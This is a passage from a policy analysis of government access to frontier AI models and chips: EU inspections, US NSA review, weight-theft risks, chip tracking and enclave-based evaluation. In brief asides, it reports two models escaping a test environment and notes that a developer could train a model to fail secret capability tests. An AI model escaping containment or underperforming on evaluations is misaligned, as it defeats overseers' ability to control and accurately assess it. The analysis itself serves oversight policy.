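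The phrase "to the extent necessary" can support this arrangement, since the Commission can keep its questions secret without switching off a volume meter. But the Commission decides what is necessary, and AI & Partners complained that a developer cannot contest the terms before it must comply. BSA proposed a logging protocol that both sides would agree on in advance, and CCIA Europe suggested controlled test environments. A developer could also keep a full log and encrypt it with a split key, half held by each side, so that neither could read it alone until the inspection was over. Key splitting would be easier here than it was in Clipper, because nobody would need the log within two hours and a leak would do limited damage.

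### What changed between the draft and the final text

The Commission published a draft on March 12, 2026 and took comments until April 9. The most important changes and near-changes were these:

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final regulation, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the Commission's access | The Commission may have the developer "disable and remove" them | It may have the developer disable them |
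| Purpose of access | A list of possible kinds, with no stated link to the purpose | Access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation |
| Employees' level of access | Included | Included, but not as an upper limit |
| Experts' security | The Commission takes it into account | The Commission also assesses it, and experts must maintain it throughout |
| Objections to an expert | No formal procedure | The developer may send reasoned observations |
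| Live data feeds | The Commission chooses the method | It still chooses, but may first invite the developer to suggest others |
| Time to answer findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

Dropping "and remove" is a small improvement, because the draft could have meant that a developer had to uninstall its logging software or even delete old records. A disabled log can be switched back on after the inspection. BSA and CCIA Europe had both asked for the whole clause to be deleted. Companies mostly won concessions on procedure and did not get the weights, the source code or the logging clause removed.

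Comments from independent security researchers are hard to find. The published warnings about intruders came mainly from trade associations whose members the Commission might inspect. The associations had other objections to inspection that served their members' interests more plainly. But their warning about logs is a good argument regardless of its source, and it fits the evidence from Athens and from Microsoft.

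### How the Commission must protect what it sees

The main safeguard is Article 78 of the AI Act, on confidentiality. According to CCIA Europe's summary, authorities may request only strictly necessary data and must have adequate and effective cybersecurity. Article 78 also requires them to delete data they no longer need. CCIA Europe complained that the draft regulation neglected these duties and wanted strict deletion rules for outside experts. The final regulation applies the relevant part of Article 78 to those experts too.

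Experts must also declare their interests and keep business secrets confidential. The Commission has to review any ties they had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. It can dismiss an expert whose security turns out to be inadequate, although the material may have leaked by then.

These duties are sensible but general. Even the US key-recovery rules of 1996 required background checks on staff and prompt reports of any compromise, but Regulation 2026/1755 requires neither for experts. It also allows one expert to inspect several rival developers. CCIA Europe warned that trade secrets could leak from one developer to another this way, and the final text responds only by having the Commission consider an expert's previous appointments. If an expert kept notes on the weaknesses of three leading models, a single breach could expose all three.

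Documents must normally be sent to the Commission electronically with an official digital signature, including any source code that a developer sends in response to preliminary findings. The signature proves who sent a file and that nobody has changed it, but doesn't stop a thief from reading it. The regulation doesn't require encryption, though the Commission may publish technical specifications for the transfer that could.

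If the Commission moves towards a fine, the accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the documents in the Commission's file in full, including those submitted by others. They must not share the documents with the company itself, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases. The rule is justified because a company should be able to see the evidence against it, but it gives more people access to secrets that a rival or business customer may have supplied.

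### Where the weights go, and who pays for a leak

The regulation allows "access to model weights" without defining it. This could mean that an inspector works with the weights on the developer's machines, or that the Commission asks for a copy to run on its own. Article 78's strict-necessity rule favours the first reading in most cases. But a developer that thought a transfer unnecessary would be arguing with the Commission, which could fine it.

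The regulation also does not specify who is liable for a leak. Under the EU treaties, a company can sue for damage that an EU institution has unlawfully caused, but it would have to show that there was a sufficiently serious breach of the law and that the breach caused its loss. This would be very hard if nobody had recorded what the inspectors did, and the regulation does not require the Commission to keep such a record in place of the developer's. A developer whose weights leaked might also struggle to estimate its loss in money, and people later attacked with the help of a stolen model would be even less likely to be compensated.

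### The four questions applied to Article 92

The inspection power does better than Clipper on most of the four questions drawn from the 1997 report. It is not covert in the way a wiretap is, because the developer receives a written decision with reasons. But if the Commission has the logs disabled, the developer would not know what happens during the inspection, and normally neither would users.

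The Commission can inspect any general-purpose model on the EU market, but each decision concerns a particular model and a stated purpose. This power is much narrower than a rule that builds access into every copy of a product. Theft of a model's weights could still do wide harm, since a single set may serve hundreds of millions of people.

Article 92 differs most from what governments wanted in the 1990s in how quickly developers must provide access. The Commission sets a deadline for each inspection, and the rules contain nothing like the old two-hour limit. A developer can therefore check each inspector's identity, create a login for that inspection alone and close it afterwards. It doesn't need a permanent channel like the ones intruders found in telephone networks, unless the Commission asks for a live data feed and leaves it running.

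The Commission's decision on how to inspect a model determines whether an outsider holds the means of access. An inspector supervised in the developer's building holds very little. An expert with a remote login holds more, and one with a copy of the weights holds everything that someone stealing the model would be after.

The answers to the National Academies' two extra questions, whether a developer would notice a theft and whether it could cancel what was stolen, depend on what the thief takes. A developer can cancel a stolen login within minutes of noticing the theft, but it can't cancel stolen weights, and it may not notice their theft if its logs are switched off. The regulation lets the Commission ask for the weights and for logging to be switched off in the same decision.

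## US government access to frontier models and their weights

The European Commission can specifically request a model's weights. The United States began its own scheme in June 2026, but the public still does not know whether it gives the government any weights or only lets it query a model.

The scheme grew out of alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Anthropic delayed the model's release and gave a preview to 150 key players in computer security, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, turns a similar head start into a government programme. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026),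 has four main steps:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
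4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that a developer can refuse to give the government access but cannot refuse the label, and cannot see or contest the test behind it. There is a good reason to keep the test secret, since a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to fail them and avoid the label.

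The government's access is subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, but the order does not define them. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose model leaked would have to rely on a contract or another law.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to work out the details in a document called the framework. They finished on time, an official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House then briefed selected companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it had no plans to show the text to anyone else.

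People briefed on the framework told Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that it applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Leaving out open-weight models makes some sense if the aim is to prevent theft, because there is little point in stealing a file that its developer is about to publish. It makes less sense if the aim is to find dangerous models before criminals can use them.

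In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Smaller developers had mostly missed the briefings. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four agencies for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) describes the framework as the rules by which the government "now governs" the technology. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, and there is no sign that the White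 House has published it since.

The framework was to contain the rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insiders, but nobody outside the briefings can check it for security weaknesses. Clipper's managers, by contrast, published their escrow procedure, so outsiders could see that one workstation briefly held both halves of every key.

### Queries or custody

In August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) explains that "access" might mean using a service that the company controls, running a copy inside a government system, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not specify which he meant or say whether any developer had provided an unreleased model.

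The order does not mention weights. Testing a model's hacking ability mostly requires its answers to questions, which the developer can provide by running the model on its own computers. But the questions are classified, so NSA staff cannot type them into an ordinary commercial service whose owner keeps logs. They would need either a specially protected service or a copy of the model held by the government.

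The government already has AI models on its networks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* report, says that intelligence agencies run classified AI models mainly in isolated data centres operated by Amazon. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. For a developer that already supplies these networks, the new scheme might only mean delivering a copy a month earlier.

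Evidence also suggests that the government often does not hold the weights of the models it uses. In May 2026 the classified networks lacked the Nvidia chips that the newest versions of ChatGPT needed, so agencies could not properly test or use those versions there. The White House had approved $9 billion for such equipment, but Congress had not, and building the data centres would take even longer. Defense One also reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during an export dispute between the company and the administration. An agency that had its own copy and was free to run it should not have lost access, although the obstacle may have been legal rather than technical.

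Whether the developer hosts the model or the government holds a copy probably varies by developer. The difference matters most after the first 30 days. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order does not specify whether the government's access then ends. A developer that hosts the model can end the access itself, but if the government holds a copy, the developer has to trust the government to delete it.

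### Whether developers can refuse

The order states that it does not authorise any licensing or preclearance requirement. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group, saying the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licence, because every developer saw what had happened to Anthropic.

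The think tank is liberal and often criticizes the president, but conservatives and libertarians reached the same view. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and in August Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor much the same.

On the other side, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), accepted the disclaimer as written but regretted it, because the order creates a test that could support mandatory review and then rules such review out. The law firm Skadden found no penalty for developers that stay out, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that those developers may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming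 trusted partners.

The critics have the stronger argument, but the two episodes do not show that the framework itself works as a licence. The export controls rest on a separate power, the administration has since lifted them, and both episodes came before the agencies had finished the framework. The episodes are still good evidence that a developer takes a risk by refusing the government. The 1996 bargain over key recovery was voluntary in the same sense, and companies were more willing to promise key recovery than to build it. A developer today has less room to stall if the government can limit the launch of a model the developer wants to sell.

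### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

A bill introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would clarify what the government can have. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Energy Department run a testing programme and require developers of the largest models to give it whatever it needed on request. That "may include" the code, the training data, the weights, the software that runs the model and details of how the developer built it.

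| | Executive Order 14409 | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models that the NSA judges able enough at hacking | Models trained with more than 10^26 calculations |
| Must developers take part? | Not formally | Yes |
| What the government gets | "Access", which the order leaves undefined | Code, data, weights and other information, on request |
| Penalty for refusing | None in the order | No release of the model, and a fine of at least $1 million a day |
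| Rules for protecting what it gets | Required in general terms, with the details secret | None |
| End of access | Not stated | The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it |

The minimum fine comes to $365 million a year, and the ban on release would cost a large developer much more.

The bill comes closer to literal escrow than any other measure discussed here, since an outside body could hold the weights themselves. Its safeguards are weaker than those of Clipper, whose designers split an 80-bit key between two agencies and required an officer to erase the rebuilt copy after use. The bill would let one department both hold and use the weights, without requiring encryption, background checks, a record of who opened the files, or notice to the developer of a breach. The department would not have to delete anything when the programme ends after seven years.

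The department could write such rules itself, and it has long experience guarding classified material. It would also have a sound reason to want the weights. The bill calls for tests at least as tough as real attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, and a thief with the weights could retrain the model to remove those safeguards. To find out what the model would then do, testers have to alter a copy of the weights. They could do that in the developer's building, but the bill does not require the department to consider that option.

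The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is unlikely to become law in this form. The bill tracker wtfvote.us's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action after the Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. The bill lapses on January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

### What a thief gains from stolen weights

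Microsoft could shut out the hackers who had its signing key by cancelling the key, because it was only useful on Microsoft's own servers. A thief runs stolen weights on other computers, where the developer can't shut the model down or see what the thief does with it.

A thief can also use stolen weights immediately, against any target, without first having to intercept a call or document, as the thief of an escrowed key must. Running a large model requires expensive computers, which would hold back a lone criminal but not a foreign intelligence service.

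In one respect, stolen weights do less harm than stolen keys, because they lose value as better models appear. If a model's value to a rival halves every six months, a copy stolen today keeps 89 percent of its value after one month, 25 percent after a year and 6 percent after two years. But a key that decrypts a recorded conversation about someone's illness may be as harmful in two years as it is now.

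A model's capacity to do harm probably falls more slowly than its commercial value. A model that can break into a hospital's computers in 2026 can still do so in 2028 if the hospital has not updated them. The timing of the American scheme makes a theft more dangerous, because the government gets access just before the trusted partners do. Someone who stole a model in that month could search for flaws while the organisations that most needed to fix them were still waiting for access.

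Weights are also much larger than keys, which helps the defender. A Clipper key was short enough to write on a scrap of paper. If a model's weights fill a terabyte, copying them over a fast office connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. If the owner limits all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to a thousandth of that speed, copying them takes about 93 days. If a government copy existed for only 30 days behind such a limit, a hacker could take less than a third of it. The limit would not stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable disk.

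### The weakest copy and the strongest

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, is the standard study of weight theft. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, and defines five levels of security. The first would stop amateurs, the third should stop most criminal gangs and dishonest insiders, and the fifth might stop the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. Reaching the fifth would take years of new engineering and help from national security agencies. One of the study's first recommendations is to keep every copy of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, and each extra copy for a government works against that.

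Developers have improved their security since then, but most of the public evidence comes from the companies themselves. When Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025, it introduced limits on outgoing data of the kind just described and required two people to approve sensitive access. It designed these measures to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, not a determined foreign government. In July 2026 OpenAI failed to keep two of its own models inside a test environment, which raises doubts about whether it could keep a skilled intruder out. RAND's study also predates models like Mythos. Thieves can now use AI to find weaknesses and defenders can use it to fix them, which makes estimates from 2024 less reliable.

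A model copy on a classified government network has security advantages. These networks never connect to the public internet, and their users have passed background checks. A commercial developer's model has to answer millions of strangers every day, and hundreds of engineers may work on the systems around it. The isolated copy would probably be harder for a foreign hacker to reach.

But the government does not keep everything on isolated networks, and all three agencies leading the scheme have had security breaches. In December 2024 the Treasury disclosed that Chinese state-backed hackers had used a key stolen from a technical support supplier to get into staff computers and unclassified documents. In January 2024 hackers entered a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans, though CISA found no evidence that they took any. The NSA lost a set of its hacking tools, which a group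 calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish in 2016. In May 2017 other hackers used one of those tools to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers around the world.

The NSA's loss of its hacking tools is the nearest parallel to a theft of model weights, because the tools were dangerous in themselves and the agency could not recall them. Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, and computers with the update were safe. But no single fix would protect people from a stolen model that can keep finding new flaws.

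The Energy Department's record with nuclear secrets is also mixed. No one is known to have stolen an American nuclear weapon. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos during the Second World War, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy. Weights resemble the design more than the weapon, since a spy can steal them by copying them. In July 2025 hackers got into a few systems of the agency that maintains the weapons, apparently without reaching classified information.

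Insiders have done much of the worst damage to classified secrets. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold the Soviet Union the keys to the Navy's cipher machines from the late 1960s and ran a spy ring until 1985. In 2016 an employee of the CIA's hacking unit copied its tools from an isolated network. An internal CIA inquiry in 2017 estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, and the higher figure would be enough for 34 copies of a one-terabyte model. Staff had shared administrators' passwords, and the network had no effective controls on portable disks. The CIA learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks published some of the material. Its investigators admitted that if a foreign state had kept the files secret, the agency might still not have known about the theft.

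The government's copy could therefore be the best protected or the worst, depending mainly on which network it is on and how many people have access to it. The framework keeps both secret. An unclassified office system would almost certainly be less secure than a leading developer's own. An isolated network with few users, strict controls on disks and a short deadline for deletion would probably be more secure.

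Even a government copy that is better protected than the developer's adds to the risk, as the earlier arithmetic on extra keyholders showed. If a developer has a 5 percent chance of losing its weights in a year, a government copy with a 1 percent chance raises the total to about 6 percent. If the developer's chance is 1 percent and the government's is 5 percent, the total is the same, but the government copy has multiplied the risk by six. Careful developers therefore have the most to lose if the government is careless. The government may also hold models from several developers at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. One intruder might then take several companies' models, including those of companies that had guarded their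 own copies well.

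## Government-access features in AI chips

Stolen weights are of little use without powerful chips to run them, and most of the best AI chips come from Nvidia, a US company. The US restricts their sale to China, but smugglers have taken some there. Some members of Congress therefore want exported chips to report their location. Nvidia has replied that building government controls into chips would repeat the mistake of the Clipper chip. This is the most direct use of the Clipper comparison in AI policy so far.

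### The H20 summons and Nvidia's reply

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The US had reversed a ban on exporting the H20 only weeks earlier, according to Daily Sabah's *China raises security concerns over Nvidia’s H20 chips*. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's statement, which cited American lawmakers' calls for "tracking and location" features. The statement also cited American experts who reportedly thought the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

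Nvidia responded within days, in both English and Chinese, Tom's Hardware reported. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that its chips contain any of these and argues that nobody should require them. It describes Clipper as a failure that "created centralized vulnerabilities" and undermined users' confidence.

Nvidia was right about the central store of keys, which was Clipper's main danger. Clipper's effect on confidence is harder to establish, because the telephones were also expensive. The flaw Matt Blaze found in 1994 let users shut the government out, but gave nobody access to anyone's calls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, a Washington policy group that opposes the tracking bill, is more clearly wrong when it writes that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor".

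### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, the bill that worried Nvidia, was introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025. The original version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in exported AI chips. A House committee later approved a revised version 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

The text has become more flexible since then. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version for the annual defence bill that would give the department a year to write its rules. The rules would cover only data-centre chips outside the United States, and an exporter might satisfy them in several ways:

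- inspections of the building where the chips are supposed to be
- regular statements from a trusted company that controls the chips, confirming that none are missing
- a "ping", in which the chip answers a server and the server works out roughly how far away it is
- any other method that the department finds reliable

The amendment also revives part of the 1996 bargain over key recovery, as it would require the department to report on whether chips with these features could be exported to more countries under looser rules. Clinton's 1996 order had ruled out the argument that foreign rivals sold the same thing. Huizenga's text, however, requires a yearly study of foreign competitors and lets the department waive the rules if, among other conditions, they unduly burden American companies.

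On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding three chip bills to the defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported the next day that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Congress still had to vote on the package.

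### How a chip can show where it is

The simplest electronic check depends on the speed of light. Suppose a Malaysian company has a licence to use a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and a trusted server in Singapore checks on it:

1. The server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
3. The server confirms that the signature came from that chip and measures how long the reply took.

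Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore. That range includes Kuala Lumpur but no part of China. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than the signal can travel.

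The server that checks a chip's location doesn't need to see the customer's data, which is the best reply to Nvidia's comparison with the Clipper chip. Tim Fist, a former engineer quoted in TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, said the method could identify the country a chip is in. Knowing the country would be enough for most export licences.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a congested network also causes delays. A smuggler can also leave a chip disconnected, so that the server gets no reply at all. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law doubts that location checks would work on a large scale for smuggled chips. Huizenga's amendment would let the Commerce Department require a report whenever a check fails, after allowing time for repairs. Inspectors would still have to visit some data centres to find out whether the network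 was at fault or the chips were gone.

In a process called attestation, a chip can use the same kind of key to show what software it is running, as the servers behind enclave-based chat services do. When the chip starts up, it signs a short fingerprint calculated from its firmware, the software built into it. A more ambitious chip would also sign fingerprints of the model weights it had loaded and a count of the calculations it had done. A regulator could then confirm that a data centre had run a model it had declared, without receiving a copy.

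Nobody can rebuild a model's weights from their fingerprint, but anyone who already has a copy of the weights can check whether the chip ran them. This reveals little when the model is published, but more when the customer's identity is secret. The chip's statement about what it ran is also only as reliable as the firmware that produced it, so it matters a great deal who can change the firmware.

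### The keys and what a thief could do with them

These checks need several private keys, which in a typical design are in different places.

| Key | Where it sits | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's own key | Inside that chip | Answer for that one chip from another country |
| The key that certifies chips as genuine | With the manufacturer | Invent chips that pass as real, and sign false reports for them |
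| The key that approves firmware | With the manufacturer | Make chips accept altered software, which could spy on customers or stop the chips working |

Unlike Clipper's keys, none of these keys can decrypt a recording of a customer's past activity, so the theft of keys from Nvidia would do a different kind of harm.

Someone who stole the certification key could defeat the location checks. The thief could create a key pair, certify it as belonging to a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and have a cheap computer there answer the checks for a chip that is actually in Shenzhen. The manufacturer could detect the forgery if it kept a list of every real chip's public key, since the thief's key would not be on it. It could also cancel the stolen certification key and certify the real chips again.

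The firmware key is more dangerous. A thief would still have to get altered firmware onto the chip, perhaps by breaking into the data centre or the manufacturer's update system, but could then read whatever the chip processed. If the chip's hardware fixes the public key used to check updates, the manufacturer cannot replace a stolen key without replacing the chip. Clipper had the same problem with its family key.

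In 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and leaked two keys that the company had used to sign software for Windows. The keys' certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some software signed with them, and criminals used them to pass off malicious programs as Nvidia's. The keys did not control the chips' firmware, but the theft shows that building no backdoors, as Nvidia has promised, is not enough to keep intruders out.

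A manufacturer needs a firmware key to fix faults whether or not Congress passes the Chip Security Act. A location check adds some risk because it adds software that answers outside messages and may contain mistakes, but it doesn't need a new key that can open customers' data.

### Reporting, reading and switching off

Nvidia's statement treats tracking, spying and remote shutdown as parts of one danger, but the objections to them differ.

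Reporting a chip's location exposes little about any one customer. The larger risk is that Huizenga's amendment would let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, which would be useful to a foreign intelligence service or a saboteur. The location check does well on the four questions drawn from the 1997 report. The customer can know about it, nobody needs an answer within two hours, and no outsider has to hold a key to the customer's data. It resembles the 1990s proposals mainly in its breadth, since it could cover every AI data centre outside the United States that uses American chips.

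Reading a customer's data would raise all the objections of 1997, but neither the original bill nor the amendment asks for it.

A remote off switch threatens a customer's business more than its privacy. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, called for something close to one in May 2025, when he told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He now plans a separate bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

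A chip-licensing scheme could fail because of a server breakdown as well as theft. Suppose each licence lasts 30 days, chips renew only on the last day, and the renewal dates are spread evenly. A three-day breakdown of the licensing server would then stop a tenth of all chips, though renewing a week early would prevent this. Someone who stole the licensing key could keep smuggled chips running indefinitely. If the system also allowed licences to be cancelled immediately, a thief might be able to shut down thousands of data centres, which is where Nvidia's warning about single points of failure is strongest.

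The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, claims that it "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. That overstates the wording of Huizenga's version, which is weaker than a ban because it provides that nothing in the section may be construed to *direct* the department to require a kill switch. The amendment would also let the department require "enhanced" features a few years later, but the department would have to prioritize reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity. A clear ban would remove the doubt without much hindering the bill's purpose of detecting smuggling.

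### Nvidia's interests and its own tracking tool

Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose features that might worry Chinese buyers. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) describes the company's campaign for permission to sell more chips to China. This commercial interest is a reason to check Nvidia's argument carefully, but not to reject it. Among the supporters, the Foundation for American Innovation also makes a commercial argument, saying that confidence about where chips end up would let American companies sell more of them abroad.

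The dispute over whether tracking is practical has turned mostly against the industry. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not confirm this account, but it has since begun doing much the same kind of tracking.

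In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software for monitoring chips. On November 30, 2026, while Congress was investigating smuggling, Nvidia made the software compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence can verify the identity and location of equipment for Commerce Department audits, and that it already covers more than 100,000 chips. In a written statement to the Senate on December 3, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive said the company had deployed the software "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling".

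This does not contradict the 2025 statement outright, because Fleet Intelligence is software that customers know about, not a hidden switch in the hardware. But Nvidia had defended optional features "controlled by the user", and these cloud companies can no longer refuse Fleet Intelligence. The software also collects more than a delay-based check needs. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it combines delays with server telemetry (readings from the machines). Depending on what they include, these readings could reveal how heavily a company uses its chips or when it starts training a large model.

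### Whether suspicion cost Nvidia sales

In the H20 affair, a foreign government publicly questioned an American product and gave an American proposal for access as a reason. This did real harm to Nvidia, which began before Congress had passed anything. The affair might seem to provide the evidence of lost foreign trust that the 1990s forecasts of lost sales lacked.

It is much less clear that buyers turned away out of fear. The complaint came from a regulator, whose government also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In January 2026 China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip with the same basic design as the H20. A caption in the Washington Examiner, citing Reuters, says Beijing was trying to balance its need for AI against the growth of its own industry. If officials had believed the H20's hardware hid a backdoor, they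 should have had much the same worry about the H200. They might have thought the risk acceptable for a few private companies, but that would still mean they cared more about getting the chips than about a possible backdoor.

The smuggling also suggests that buyers don't distrust Nvidia's chips enough to go without them, since they take legal risks to get them. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang told senators on December 3 that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled. These buyers may, however, expect to disable or block any tracking software, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of how they would react to a check they could not avoid.

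The clearest recent interruption in chip sales outside China came from export rules. Morales (2026, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*) relayed a report that Nvidia had halted deliveries to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia because data centres there now needed export licences. In July, Beijing called the three American chip bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This objection is mainly about losing access to chips.

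Export limits and Chinese industrial policy therefore seem to have affected sales more than suspicion of access features did, though nobody has published figures that separate the three. The foreign cloud companies that now have to run Fleet Intelligence will provide a better test. If they stay with Nvidia even though they could get enough chips elsewhere, tracking probably matters little to them, but if they stay because they have no alternative, it will be hard to tell what they think of tracking.

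### Foreign customers of AI model services

Nvidia's experience is weak reassurance for companies that sell access to AI models. Nvidia's customers have few good substitutes, and replacing a data centre full of chips is slow and expensive. A business that buys access to a model over the internet can often switch providers in weeks. A model provider could therefore lose many customers over distrust that would barely affect a chipmaker.

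Customers can also protect themselves better from a suspect chip than from a suspect service. A bank that runs chips in its own building can watch what they send out and cut the connection, but it can't see who reads the questions it sends to a model in another country.

A bank that uses an AI model should care more about what a foreign government inspects than about whether it inspects anything. American officials who test an unreleased model's hacking ability learn nothing about the bank's clients, but European inspectors with access to a live model's servers might see those clients' conversations. A provider that wants to keep foreign customers therefore has a strong commercial reason to let inspectors test a separate copy of the model, on machines that hold no customer data.

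## Ways to check a model without handing over copies or keys

A separate test copy keeps inspectors away from customers' conversations, but if the developer holds it, the developer can read the test questions, and if the inspectors hold it, there is a second place from which the weights can be stolen. Several methods are meant to avoid both problems, and the simplest is to send the inspectors to the developer.

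### Inspectors on the developer's premises

Inspectors can work on the developer's machines under supervision and leave with only their findings. This largely answers the 1997 objection to outside keyholders, because it creates no new target for thieves except the inspectors' notes and memories.

METR's review of Anthropic in autumn 2026 gives an idea of the work involved. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week stay by METR staff whose combined hours equalled about 2.5 full-time jobs. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. The European Commission's 36-person evaluation unit could in theory run 14 reviews of that size at once if it did nothing else.

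The main weakness is that inspectors depend on their host. In November 2024, lawyers for the New York Times told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased about a week of their experts' work from a machine OpenAI had set up for them to search its training data. The lawyers did not think this was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change that the newspaper's side had requested. A disk that belongs to the inspectors but never leaves the building would have prevented the loss, but it would not stop a dishonest developer from showing inspectors a more cautious model than the one customers use.

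### Tests inside a secure enclave

In a secure enclave, two organisations can run a test together without reading each other's material. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Each side supplies an invented stand-in for its secret, so that a researcher can see the format.
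2. The researcher writes the test using the stand-ins and submits the code, with rules on what may go in and come out.
3. Both sides read and sign the code. They can also check a signed statement from the hardware about the software inside the enclave.
4. Each side sends its real material to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave runs the test and returns the results only to the people entitled to them.
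5. The enclave erases what is left and shuts down.

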